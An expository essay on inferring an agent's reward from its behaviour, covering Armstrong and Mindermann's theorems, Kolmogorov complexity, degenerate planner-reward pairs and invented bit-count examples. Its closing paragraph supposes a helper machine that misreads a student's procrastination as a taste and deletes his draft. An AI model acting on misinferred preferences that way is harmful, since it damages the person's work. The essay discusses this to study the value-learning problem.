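# Description lengths of contrived reward explanations for a policy

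## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and measuring description length

A contrived reward explanation accounts for an agent's behaviour with a reward made up to fit it. One can say of any person that she wanted to do exactly what she did, or that she wanted the opposite and is unfailingly bad at getting it. Neither account is useful to someone who wants to help her, but both predict her behaviour perfectly, so an observer who has only her behaviour as evidence needs another reason to reject them. Many people would reject them as gerrymandered, on the ground that a good explanation is simple. Whether simplicity rules them out depends on how many bits it takes to write each explanation down, which one can count, at least in principle.

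Economists infer preferences from purchases, and cognitive scientists study how people infer one another's aims. In machine learning, inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward written by a programmer and learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse methods usually assume that the person being observed acts optimally, apart from random mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that human mistakes are systematic, and gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that assumes this person is roughly rational may predict his smoking very well but still be wrong about what he values.

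### The smoker in formal terms

Suppose a man buys cigarettes at a kiosk every morning but says he wants to quit. A *state* is everything about his situation that affects what happens next, such as where he is, whether he has money and when he last smoked. An *action* is something he can do in that state, such as buying cigarettes or walking past. His *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives his action in every state, including states in which nobody has seen him, such as one where the kiosk has tripled its prices. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. One reward function might assign +1 to every purchase, and another −1.

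Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a *planner* between the reward and the policy. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the man's foresight, confusion and weakness of will, and the reward contains all of his aims. A planner p and a reward R form a *compatible pair* when p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward, reproduces exactly what he does in every state.

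At least two pairs are compatible with the man's behaviour. In the first, he enjoys smoking and is competent at getting what he enjoys. In the second, he cares about his health, but his planner favours immediate pleasure. His talk of quitting is also behaviour, so it belongs to π and both pairs have to reproduce it. Most listeners would take this talk as evidence for the second pair, but the first can reproduce it with a little extra reward for sounding sensible in front of friends.

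The choice of planner can reverse the verdict on the reward. Evans and his co-authors simulated a diner who ate at a donut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. Their model allowed for a diner who sets out for the café and gives in when the donuts are near, and it put a probability of 0.59 on the diner preferring the café. A model with no room for temptation inferred a preference for donuts from the same three trips, and had to write off the visit to the café as noise. (0.59 is hardly a confident verdict. And the model had only a few kinds of planner to choose from, all of them ones that the researchers thought plausible.)

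Watching more than three trips would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by assuming an observer who knows the whole policy and how the environment responds to every action, so further watching would add nothing. They contrast the ambiguity that remains with two older ones. The first is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second is that several rewards may recommend the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. When the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, watching it in more environments may not help.

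### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line, and the paper calls it trivial. Let p be the planner that ignores its input, the reward, and always returns π. If π is a man's policy of buying cigarettes, p is compatible with a reward for smoking, a reward for avoiding tobacco, or a reward for collecting stamps. Each of these rewards forms a *degenerate pair* with p, meaning a pair that is constructed mechanically from the policy and whose reward gives no information about what the man wants. The policy therefore doesn't restrict the reward, and it hardly restricts the planner, which only has to be capable of producing π.

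Perhaps an observer who cannot tell what the man wants could still serve him tolerably well by hedging. The standard measure here is *regret*, the value lost, by the lights of a given reward, by following one policy instead of the best one:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

where V(π, R) is the total reward one expects from following π, and V\*(R) is the total from the best policy for R. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on hedging. Whatever policy one follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward:

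max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Their theorem concerns a machine that receives its reward through a channel that may corrupt the signal in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to inferring a reward from behaviour, arguing that an unknown planner distorts the reward just as thoroughly.

The proof compares a policy's regret under a reward R with its regret under the mirror image of R. Everitt and his co-authors use rewards between 0 and 1, so the mirror image is 1 − R. Armstrong and Mindermann use rewards between −1 and 1, so the mirror image is −R, which makes the argument even shorter. In their version, R is the reward with the widest gap between the best attainable total, M, and the worst, m. This gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. Any policy that earns V under R has regret M − V. Under −R it earns −V, while the best policy earns −m, so its regret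 is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

Suppose a helper does the smoker's shopping for ten days and decides each day whether to buy cigarettes. Under R, each day with cigarettes is worth 1 and each day without them is worth −1, and −R reverses these values. The largest possible regret is 20. Always buying has a regret of 0 under R and 20 under −R. Buying on five of the ten days has a regret of 10 under either, and no other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later, similar theorem, with an example in which the reward is in one of two states and the agent does not know which. The agent can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value in either case.

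The bound is a worst case over every reward there is, the stamp collecting included, and nobody seriously thinks that all of these are live possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that the result is unsurprising, since it assumes nothing about the planner. The same point in terms of probability is that the chance of seeing π given a reward R is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ over p of P(π | R, p) · P(p)

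and the sum has no value until somebody supplies P(p), a prior over planners.

### Why simplicity is the usual way out

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, after Wolpert and Macready's theorem about searching for the highest point of an unknown function. Averaged over all functions, with each counted equally, no search method beats any other, and a method that climbs uphill finds the peak no sooner than one that walks downhill. The result depends on counting each function equally. Almost all functions have no pattern, so the points already visited don't help predict the rest.

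In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) replaced the equal weighting of all functions with a prior that gives more weight to functions with short programs. The no-free-lunch theorem then fails, so some methods do better than others in any large enough search space. This matches the common-sense expectation that if a hundred observations all lie on a simple polynomial, the next will too.

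A simplicity prior helps search only slightly. A function that is 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1, has a very short description (its form, plus the location of the point), but it is still very hard to search because finding a 0 gives no hint of where the 1 is. The prior helps much more with prediction, where methods that start from it are in a certain sense theoretically optimal. Inferring a reward from behaviour is more like prediction than search, so it is reasonable to expect a simplicity prior to work there too.

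Two rival hypotheses about a sequence usually predict different symbols at some point, and the data can then distinguish between them. Compatible pairs, however, all predict the same action in every state. Each gives the policy a probability of 1, so seeing the whole policy doesn't change the odds between any two of them, and any preference for one over another has to come from the prior.

### Counting bits

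The usual formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the complexity K(x) of an object x as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, on some fixed general-purpose machine. A string of a million zeros is simple because its program needs only a short instruction to print zeros, about 20 bits for the number of zeros, and around 10 more to mark where that number ends. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Most strings are similarly hard to compress, since at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

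The definition requires that no complete program be the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the quantities 2^−K(x) then add up to at most 1 over all objects, so they can serve as prior weights. The *simplicity prior* gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K. Each bit saved doubles the weight, so an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable.

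All of this applies to finite strings, and a reward that may take any real value between −1 and 1 generally isn't one, because its digits can go on for ever. Making both the set of states and the set of possible reward values finite, as Everitt and Krakovna's paper does, solves this. With ten states, two actions and three reward values, a policy is a list of ten choices, so there are 1,024 policies. A reward function is a table of twenty entries, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, reward functions. A planner is then also finite, because it is a list that gives one policy for each reward function. Written out in full, the list would be enormous, but K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and "take whichever action has the higher reward, and the first one if they tie" is a complete planner in one line.

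No program can compute K(x) for every x, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain. Finding a program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but no general procedure can show that no shorter program exists. The arguments therefore have to compare complexities rather than start from a known value for an actual smoker, and they rely mostly on three facts.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object depends on the programming language used to describe it, but changing the language shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. For example, putting a Java-to-LISP translator in front of any Java description makes it a LISP description, and the same works in the other direction. If each translator takes 5,000 bits, including end markers, the two languages never differ by more than 5,000 bits on the complexity of any object. The constant can be arbitrarily large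 for a perverse enough language, so people can dispute which languages are reasonable.

Another fact is that processing an object adds little to its complexity. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the rule for any computable function f:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x or f. Let x be a record of the smoker's last 1,000 days, with a 1 for each day he bought cigarettes and a 0 for each day he did not, and let f swap the ones and zeros. If the shortest program for x has 400 bits and the swap takes 30, then the swapped record costs at most about 430. Swapping twice restores x, so the original can't cost much more than the swapped version either. Other functions destroy information, and then the result may be far simpler than x: a function that overwrites every entry with 0 leaves a string that takes a couple of dozen bits.

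The last fact is the chain rule, which gives the price of two objects together:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*) + O(1)

x\* is the shortest program for x, and K(y | x\*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x\* as input. Suppose the man's purchases are as irregular as coin tosses, so that describing x takes about 1,000 bits, and let y be a record of the days on which he smoked. If y matches x on all but three days, a program given x\* only has to specify those three days, which takes about 10 bits each. Describing both records together then takes roughly 1,030 bits, plus a constant. If y were instead an unrelated run of coin tosses, the two would take about 2,000 bits.

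The chain rule uses x\*, the shortest program that outputs x, instead of x itself because x\* carries slightly more information. Running x\* gives x, and its length is K(x), which no program can compute from x in general. If x replaced x\*, the equation could be off by an amount that grows like the logarithm of the length of x, perhaps ten bits for a record of 1,000 days. For a planner p and a reward R, the chain rule is K(p, R) = K(p) + K(R | p\*) + O(1), so a reward that a short program can compute from its planner adds almost nothing to the total description length, however complicated it would be to describe by itself.

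## How contrived explanations are built from the policy

The easiest way to get a compatible pair is to start from a program for the policy, which takes the smoker's situation as input and returns his action. A few extra lines of code, called the *wrapper*, turn this program into a planner and a reward that together give back the same policy. The wrapper is the same for every policy, so its length doesn't depend on how complicated the policy is. The pair therefore has a description length of K(π) plus a constant.

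### The policy inside the planner or the reward

The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 ignores the reward and always returns π, so it already contains the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the *indifferent planner* and write it p_π. They pair it with the reward that is 0 for every state and action, which is very short to describe. The pair (p_π, 0) is compatible because p_π(0) = π. According to this pair, the smoker wants nothing and buys cigarettes mechanically. Besides π itself, the description needs only an instruction to ignore the input and the zero function.

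Pairing p_π with a reward for collecting stamps would add the length of describing stamp collecting. A simplicity prior therefore discourages some contrived explanations. Among all the rewards that fit p_π, it favours those with short descriptions, but one of the shortest is the reward that is zero everywhere.

The policy can go into the reward instead. The *greedy planner* p_g picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward in the current state:

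p_g(R)(s) = argmax over a of R(s, a)

The reward function paired with p_g is R_π, which is 1 if the action is the one π would take in that state and 0 otherwise. Exactly one action in each state earns 1, so p_g picks π(s) in every state, and p_g(R_π) = π. According to this pair, the smoker always wants to do exactly what he is doing.

This wrapper is short too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that argmax needs little more than a loop over the actions, a comparison with the best value so far, and somewhere to store the result. Computing the reward R_π requires a call to the program for π and a test of whether two actions are the same.

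Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward gives another degenerate pair, and the only extra code is the two sign changes. The *anti-greedy planner* −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward −R_π is −1 for the policy's own action π(s) and 0 for every other action, so −p_g picks π(s). This also follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of the negative of a planner, −p(R) = p(−R), which gives −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. Under this pair, the smoker hates everything he does and always does it. Changing both signs also works on any other compatible pair, including the one that people would accept.

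A helper would treat the man very differently depending on which of these accounts she believed. If she believed (p_g, R_π), she would do his shopping exactly as he does it. If she believed (−p_g, −R_π), she would do anything else, and wouldn't mind what, because every departure from his policy is equally good. If she believed (p_π, 0), she would think it impossible to help or harm him. The accounts describe his mistakes just as crudely. He has no regret under the zero reward or R_π, while under −R_π he loses 1 at every step, the most he can lose under that reward.

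There are many more pairs of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann mention splitting the states in two with a simple rule, then using p_π and the zero reward in one part and p_g and R_π in the other. If the rule separates weekdays from weekends, then under the mixed pair the man has no aims on weekdays and wants to do exactly what he does on weekends. The mixed pair's description is about as long as those of the other pairs, plus the length of the splitting rule.

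### The policy inside the agent's beliefs

People often explain odd behaviour with an odd belief instead of an odd desire. A man who never steps on a crack in the pavement may want the same things as everyone else but believe that stepping on one will kill his mother. Beliefs about the environment belong to the planner, so one can keep the reward unchanged and choose a planner that is perfectly rational except for its false model of the world.

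Such a model exists for any policy. It adds an imaginary state, a pit with no way out. In every state s, the model predicts that every action except π(s) leads to the pit. The reward is −1 for each step in the pit and 0 everywhere else, which expresses an ordinary wish to avoid disaster. A planner that finds the best policy under this model returns π, because π(s) is the only safe action in any state. On this account, the smoker believes that a plague will break out the first morning he walks past the kiosk without buying anything.

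With a reward that is 0 everywhere outside the pit, the planner only needs information about which actions lead there, which it gets by calling the program for π. The description length is again K(π) plus a constant, but the constant is somewhat larger because the wrapper has to include a planner that can look ahead.

Experience wouldn't correct the belief either, if the false model matches the real environment as long as the agent follows π. (This adds a description of the environment, which the observer already has.) The agent's observations would all match the model's predictions, and it would never find out what really follows a departure from π because it never departs.

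One can also make the imagined disaster so bad that no lifetime total of rewards between −1 and 1 could compensate for it. The planner then returns π for every reward function, including the one for stamp collecting. Since a planner is only a function from rewards to policies, this planner is the same as the indifferent planner p_π. The formalism therefore cannot distinguish someone too terrified to act on his desires from someone who has no desires and follows a script.

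### Policies that involve chance

Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, which give one action in each state, and note that these can also imitate pseudo-random behaviour. A truly random policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s). The indifferent planner works without change, since it can return a random policy as easily as a deterministic one. The greedy planner fails because argmax always picks a single action.

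A planner that is itself random solves this. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often use one called the *softmax* or Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes mistakes at random but makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its simplest form it considers only the immediate reward, and it chooses action a with probability

exp R(s, a) / Σ over b of exp R(s, b)

Now let the reward be the logarithm of the policy, R(s, a) = log π(a|s). The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the numerator is π(a|s). The denominator is the sum of π(b|s) over all actions b, which is 1. The planner therefore chooses a with probability π(a|s), as the policy does. For instance, if a man buys cigarettes on four mornings out of five, the reward is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for buying and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for walking past.

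This still works when the planner looks ahead, at least in the maximum-entropy version, where the value of a state is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each action. If every later state has a value of 0, the exponentials sum to 1, so the current state has a value of log 1 = 0. Every state then has the same value, so looking ahead never changes the choice.

An action that the policy never takes has a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. One has to either allow minus infinity as a reward or replace the 0 with a tiny probability. The logarithm can also fall below −1, outside the range of rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann allow. To fix this, one can divide the reward by a large enough constant and have the planner multiply it by the same constant.

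For a random policy, K(π) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the probabilities, not the outcomes. For example, a policy of tossing a fair coin every morning takes one line to describe, however many times the coin is tossed.

### Rewarding the policy and rewarding the record

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah uses almost the same construction to argue that every policy maximises some utility function, including policies that nobody would call goal-directed. Coherence arguments conclude that a rational agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. They use examples like someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will therefore pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with. Some people have inferred from these arguments that a sufficiently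 intelligent AI system must pursue goals, and must therefore be dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong. Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because a policy can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

His utility function gives 1 to an action a after a history h if the agent's policy would take a after h, and 0 otherwise. That policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. This is R_π with the history in place of the state.

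In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an AI system to maximise it. They had already used a function similar to this one to show that a suitable reward function exists. They took the set H of all histories in which the system behaves acceptably, and gave a reward of 1 if and only if the history so far belongs to H. As long as H isn't empty, some reward function leads to acceptable behaviour. This doesn't show how to find H.

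The two rules differ in how they treat departures from π. If H contains only the histories in which the agent has always followed π, a single departure ends the reward permanently, whereas under Shah's utility the agent receives reward again as soon as it resumes following π. This matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose that following π ends a game after three moves, while one departure would keep it going for a hundred. Under Shah's rule, a far-sighted agent would depart once and then receive 1 for each remaining move. If the game never ends, either rule works, and the greedy planner avoids the problem because it never looks ahead.

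The stricter rule has a different weakness. Once the agent departs from the policy, every action earns 0, so the reward no longer determines what the agent does. This reward reproduces the policy only for an agent that has never departed from it, whereas p_g and R_π reproduce the policy in every state.

Shah also considers an observer who sees only which history the agent chose. Most of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem concern gambles. In a world without chance, they require little more than that preferences contain no cycles, and ranking the history that happened above the histories the agent passed up always meets this requirement. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah and likewise argues that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that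 ranks the observed history above every other.

An online reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One obvious place to look for that connection is the length of the utility function, which depends greatly on whether the function rewards the policy or the record.

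Let h\* be the observed history, and let U be 1 for h\* and 0 for every other history. Any program for U contains h\* in some form, because running it on all possible histories in order until it returns 1 recovers h\*. So K(U) equals K(h\*) up to an additive constant.

A history consists of observations as well as actions: what the kiosk charged, whether it was raining, who else was in the queue. Even if the man's behaviour is perfectly regular, these details are partly noise, and each day adds bits that no program can compress away. A description of U has to include them all, although they are facts about the weather and the queue and not about the man. (If the policy and the environment were both simple and free of chance, h\* would be short too. A program could simulate the whole history and would only need to know when to stop.)

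R_π contains none of this. It takes the state as input and calls the program for π, so its description length is K(π) plus the length of the wrapper, whether after ten days or ten years.

Suppose someone has a good explanation of the man's behaviour, with a reasonable account of his aims and weaknesses, that takes a large but fixed number of bits. After one morning at the kiosk, a utility that rewards only the recorded behaviour will be far shorter than this explanation. But the utility has to include the record, which grows with every day's noise, so it eventually becomes longer. Each further bit of noise then halves its weight relative to the explanation.

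The difference between the record and the good explanation comes from noise in the observations, which the record has to include and which a policy takes as given. Randomness in the man's own choices doesn't add to this difference. If he tosses a coin each morning, the record needs one more bit a day to include the outcome, but the good explanation also loses a factor of two each morning because it gave that outcome a probability of only one half.

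The record is also useless for prediction, because U singles out a history that ends today and implies nothing about tomorrow. One could write a separate utility function for each way tomorrow might go, but only one would turn out to be right.

Unlike U, R_π predicts future behaviour exactly as well as the good explanation does, because both reproduce π, and the description of R_π doesn't get longer as data accumulate. The objection that a contrived reward merely memorises the past therefore applies to U but not to R_π. In practice, an observer with limited data has to guess at the policy, and more data will rule out some of the guesses. But every candidate policy has its own version of R_π, with the same fixed extra description length, so learning more about the policy supports the contrived explanation as much as the good one.

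### Why no compatible pair is much shorter

A description length of K(π) plus a constant is close to the shortest possible for a compatible pair, because anyone who has such a pair can compute the policy from it.

Take any compatible pair (p, R), however sensible or silly. A fixed program can apply p to R, and the result is π, so the rule for processed objects gives

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

where a covers the instruction to apply a planner to a reward. In other words, K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − a for every compatible pair.

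In the other direction, each degenerate pair is the program for π plus a wrapper. If b is enough to cover the longest of the three wrappers, then K(p_π, 0), K(p_g, R_π) and K(−p_g, −R_π) are all at most K(π) + b. Putting the two bounds together, for any compatible pair (p, R),

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

Neither a nor b depends on the policy. For an agent as complicated as a human being, both should be tiny compared with K(π).

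The lower bound can look wrong at first, because a goal often seems much shorter than the behaviour it leads to. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task involves planning. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, but a table of the best move in every position would be too large to write out.

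The size of the table doesn't matter to K(π), however. A program that contains the rules, searches every possible continuation and picks the best move would output the entire table, and it would be only slightly longer than the rules. Whenever a short planner and a short reward generate a policy, the policy also has a short program, namely the one that contains the planner and the reward. That program might take longer than the age of the universe to run, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. (Whether a measure that counts it would give a different answer is a separate matter.)

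The bound still holds when an explanation includes beliefs as well as desires. If a fixed program can compute the best policy π for a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ, then K(π) ≤ K(U, ζ) + O(1), so the shortest joint description of U and ζ can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.

### F-complexity and Proposition 7

Armstrong and Mindermann get to the same conclusion by a route that never mentions K(π). They begin with six basic operations:

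- f₁(p) = (p, 0) attaches the zero reward to a planner.
- f₂(R) = (p_g, R) attaches the greedy planner to a reward.
- f₃(p, R) = p(R) applies a planner to a reward.
- f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R) changes the sign of both.
- f₅(π) = p_π turns a policy into its indifferent planner.
- f₆(π) = R_π turns a policy into the reward for following it.

Chaining these operations converts any compatible pair into a degenerate one. F₁ applies f₃, f₅ and f₁ in that order to extract π from the pair, build p_π and attach the zero reward. F₂ applies f₃, f₆ and f₂, which gives (p_g, R_π). F₃ applies F₂ and then f₄, which changes both signs to give (−p_g, −R_π). F₄ is f₄ by itself.

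The *F-complexity* of a programming language L is the largest number of bits that any of these four conversions can add to any pair:

max over (p, R) and i of [ K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ]

where K_L is Kolmogorov complexity measured in L. This number can't be negative. Applying F₄ twice restores the original pair, so if F₄ makes one pair shorter, it must make another longer by the same amount.

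A language is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann call it simply reasonable if c is a number they "feel is intuitively low enough". They count a pair among the lowest-complexity pairs if it is within c bits of the shortest.

Their Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language all three degenerate pairs are among the pairs of lowest complexity compatible with π. To prove it, let (p, R) be the shortest compatible pair, whatever that turns out to be. F₁ converts it into (p_π, 0), and in a c-reasonable language the conversion adds at most c bits, so

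K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c

The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two pairs.

The proof is short because the definition of a reasonable language already contains most of what it needs. I think the substantive claim is Armstrong and Mindermann's assertion that the languages people actually use have a small F-complexity. This is a fairer reading than the possible objection that they call a language reasonable if their conclusion holds in it.

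The support for this claim is informal and rests on each of the six operations taking only a few lines of code. The general rule about processing also supports it. Each F_i is a computable function with a program of some length, so every general-purpose language has a finite F-complexity, and only the size of c is in dispute.

In some languages c is huge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language in which the string "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormous number of bits, so the degenerate pairs are far above the minimum. The definition excludes this language because its F-complexity is also enormous: F₁ turns a pair with a one-symbol description into a pair with a gigantic one. What counts as a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem, but an observer couldn't use this language anyway, because designing it would require already knowing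 the intended pair, which is what the observer is trying to infer.

Even in a reasonable language, Proposition 7 guarantees only that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum length, so some other compatible pair could be shorter than all three by as much as c bits. That difference may be negligible next to the length of a human policy, but it can still greatly change the odds under the simplicity prior. No general procedure can find the shortest pair, because K isn't computable, and switching to another reasonable language could change which pair is shortest. The proposition also doesn't determine how far the intended pair is from the minimum, which depends on how much information that pair contains beyond the policy.

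## The negated reward and the odds the prior assigns

Proposition 7 is about explanations close to the minimum length, while Proposition 8, also from Armstrong and Mindermann, covers compatible pairs of any length. For any explanation of an agent's behaviour, there is another of about the same length in which the agent wants exactly the opposite. If one explanation is that the smoker wants to be healthy and sometimes fails, the other is that he wants to ruin his health but mostly acts against that goal by looking after himself.

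### Changing both signs

As with the greedy planner, changing both signs of any compatible pair leaves the behaviour as it was:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

This change is the conversion F₄, so in a c-reasonable language it adds at most c bits:

K_L(−p, −R) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c

Applying F₄ again restores (p, R) and also adds at most c bits, so K_L(p, R) ≤ K_L(−p, −R) + c. Together, the two inequalities give Proposition 8:

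| K_L(p, R) − K_L(−p, −R) | ≤ c

Armstrong gave an earlier, less formal version of the theorem in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, and remarked there that such pairs differ only "by two minus signs".

The proof uses no facts about the policy, the planner or the reward. The negated pair is within c bits of the intended pair whether the intended pair is the shortest of all or thousands of bits longer than the degenerate pairs. Showing that human aims are simple would therefore provide a good argument against the indifferent planner, but not against −R.

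Using the negated pair to predict what the smoker will do is harmless, but a helper goes wrong if she takes −R from the pair and maximizes it with her own planner, which doesn't reverse the reward. The policy that maximizes −R minimizes R, so her regret under R is the full M − m, twice what she would lose by hedging evenly between R and −R.

The opposite reward can come with a plausible planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want Bob and call because his confidence suggests he has the tens, hoping to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives, and both versions of Alice are rational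 given what she believes about Bob's cards. Most people would decide between them by watching her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already make many normative assumptions when they judge one another this way.

### Four explanations of a walk

Turning a bound of c bits into odds requires the lengths of the programs, which a small invented example can supply.

An agent moves on a grid of 32 × 32 cells, and in each cell it can step up, down, left or right. A lookup table for its policy needs 2 bits for each of the 1,024 cells, or 2,048 bits. But in all except 40 cells, the agent follows a shortest route to a goal cell. Everyone who knows the agent regards the 40 turns off the route as mistakes, so the intended planner-reward pair puts the goal in the reward and both the route-finding and the mistakes in the planner.

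Specifying the goal takes 10 bits, because it is one of 1,024 = 2^10 cells. We assume the path planner takes 200 bits. There are about 2^240 ways to choose the 40 cells where the agent deviates from the planner, so specifying them takes about 240 bits. In each of these cells, the agent takes one of the three actions the planner would not have taken, which adds 40 × log₂ 3, or about 63 bits. The deviations therefore take about 303 bits, which brings the total for the intended pair to about 513 bits.

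Assume also that the two sign changes take 10 bits, the wrapper for (p_π, 0) takes 15, the wrapper for (p_g, R_π) takes 30, and no shorter programs exist. These assumptions are made up, like the 200 bits for the planner. The simplicity prior then favors the shorter of two explanations by odds of 2 to the power of their difference in length.

| Pair | What its program contains | Bits | Odds in favour of the intended pair |
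|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R), intended | path planner, goal, 40 deviations | 513 | – |
| (−p, −R) | the same, with two sign changes | 523 | 1,024 to 1 |
| (p_π, 0) | the policy, ignoring the reward | 528 | 32,768 to 1 |
| (p_g, R_π) | the policy, as a reward for following it | 543 | about 1.07 billion to 1 |

If these were the only candidates, the intended pair would have a probability of 99.90%, and its negation would have nearly all of the rest, 0.098%.

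The intended pair wins because the example assumes that it is also the shortest way to write the policy, so that every rival is the same program with something added. Suppose instead that describing the agent's aims and mistakes properly took 20 bits that the policy doesn't need. The intended pair would rise to 533 bits, and (p_π, 0), still at 528, would be 32 times as probable. The negated pair would rise to 543 and stay exactly as far behind as before. (The direction of that gap is also an assumption. Many path planners minimise a cost, and in a language built around them the extra sign changes would fall on the pair that maximises a reward.)

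A helper who took over the walk would act very differently depending on which of the four rewards she believed in. Let R give 0.99^n for reaching the goal after n steps. From a start 30 steps away, a helper who believes in R walks straight there and earns 0.74. Suppose the agent's own mistakes add 6 steps to this route. A helper who believes in R_π copies them and earns 0.70. One who believes in the zero reward has no reason to go anywhere. One who believes in −R makes sure she never reaches the goal and earns 0, the lowest value possible. The negated reward is the most likely of the three wrong answers, and the only one that gives the helper a reason to do the worst thing available.

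A cruder alternative is a verbatim list of the actions seen so far. Suppose an observer watches the agent set out from one random cell after another, and records each step in 2 bits. The list is shorter than the intended pair for the first 256 steps, but becomes longer at the 257th, when it reaches 514 bits. After 1,000 steps it is 1,487 bits longer, and still doesn't predict step 1,001. The lookup table does predict the agent's actions, but it is 1,535 bits longer than the intended pair. The prior therefore gives overwhelming odds in favour of "walks to the goal, with 40 exceptions" as a description of what the agent does. The ways of dividing that behaviour into a planner and a reward differ by only 10 to 30 bits.

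### Errors recoded as tastes

The intended pair treats the 40 deviations as errors. Another explanation is that the agent never errs and likes to deviate in those 40 cells. The planner is then the flawless 200-bit path planner, and the list of deviations moves into the reward.

If the rewards for turning aside are too small, the planner ignores them, and if they are too large, it walks back to collect them again. It may also change its route elsewhere to pass through more of the 40 cells. One solution is to give the agent, for each listed turn, a reward exactly equal to the value it loses through the detour's delay, and to give it a small penalty for any other action in that cell. Every cell then has the same value as it had when only the goal was rewarded, so the planner gains nothing by changing its route elsewhere. It also gains nothing by going back for a second reward, which only makes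 up for the lost time. In the 40 cells, the penalties make the listed turn the best action, so the policy is exactly π.

The reward now takes 10 bits for the goal and 303 for the tastes, and the planner takes 200. The sum is again 513, plus the bits needed to state the rule about payments and fines. The 200 bits were assumed to include the original planner's rule for making mistakes, so only the difference in length between the two rules counts. If the new rule is 12 bits longer, the new pair takes 525 bits.

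A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that moving every bias into the goals should make the goals more complicated. It does here, since the reward grows from 10 bits to 313. But the planner shrinks from 503 bits to 200, and a prior on the whole pair depends only on the total, which stays at 513 bits.

Mixed accounts treat some of the deviations as errors and the rest as tastes. Sorting 40 deviations into two kinds takes up to 40 more bits, so any particular mixture is about 2^40 times less probable than the account that treats them all as tastes. But there are 2^40 mixtures, so together they have about as much weight as that account. The prior provides almost no information about whether a given deviation is a mistake.

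A helper has to know whether a person's behaviour comes from a mistake or a preference, because she should correct mistakes but leave preferences alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that he underestimated the work. An observer who instead attributes his behaviour to an excessive preference for immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

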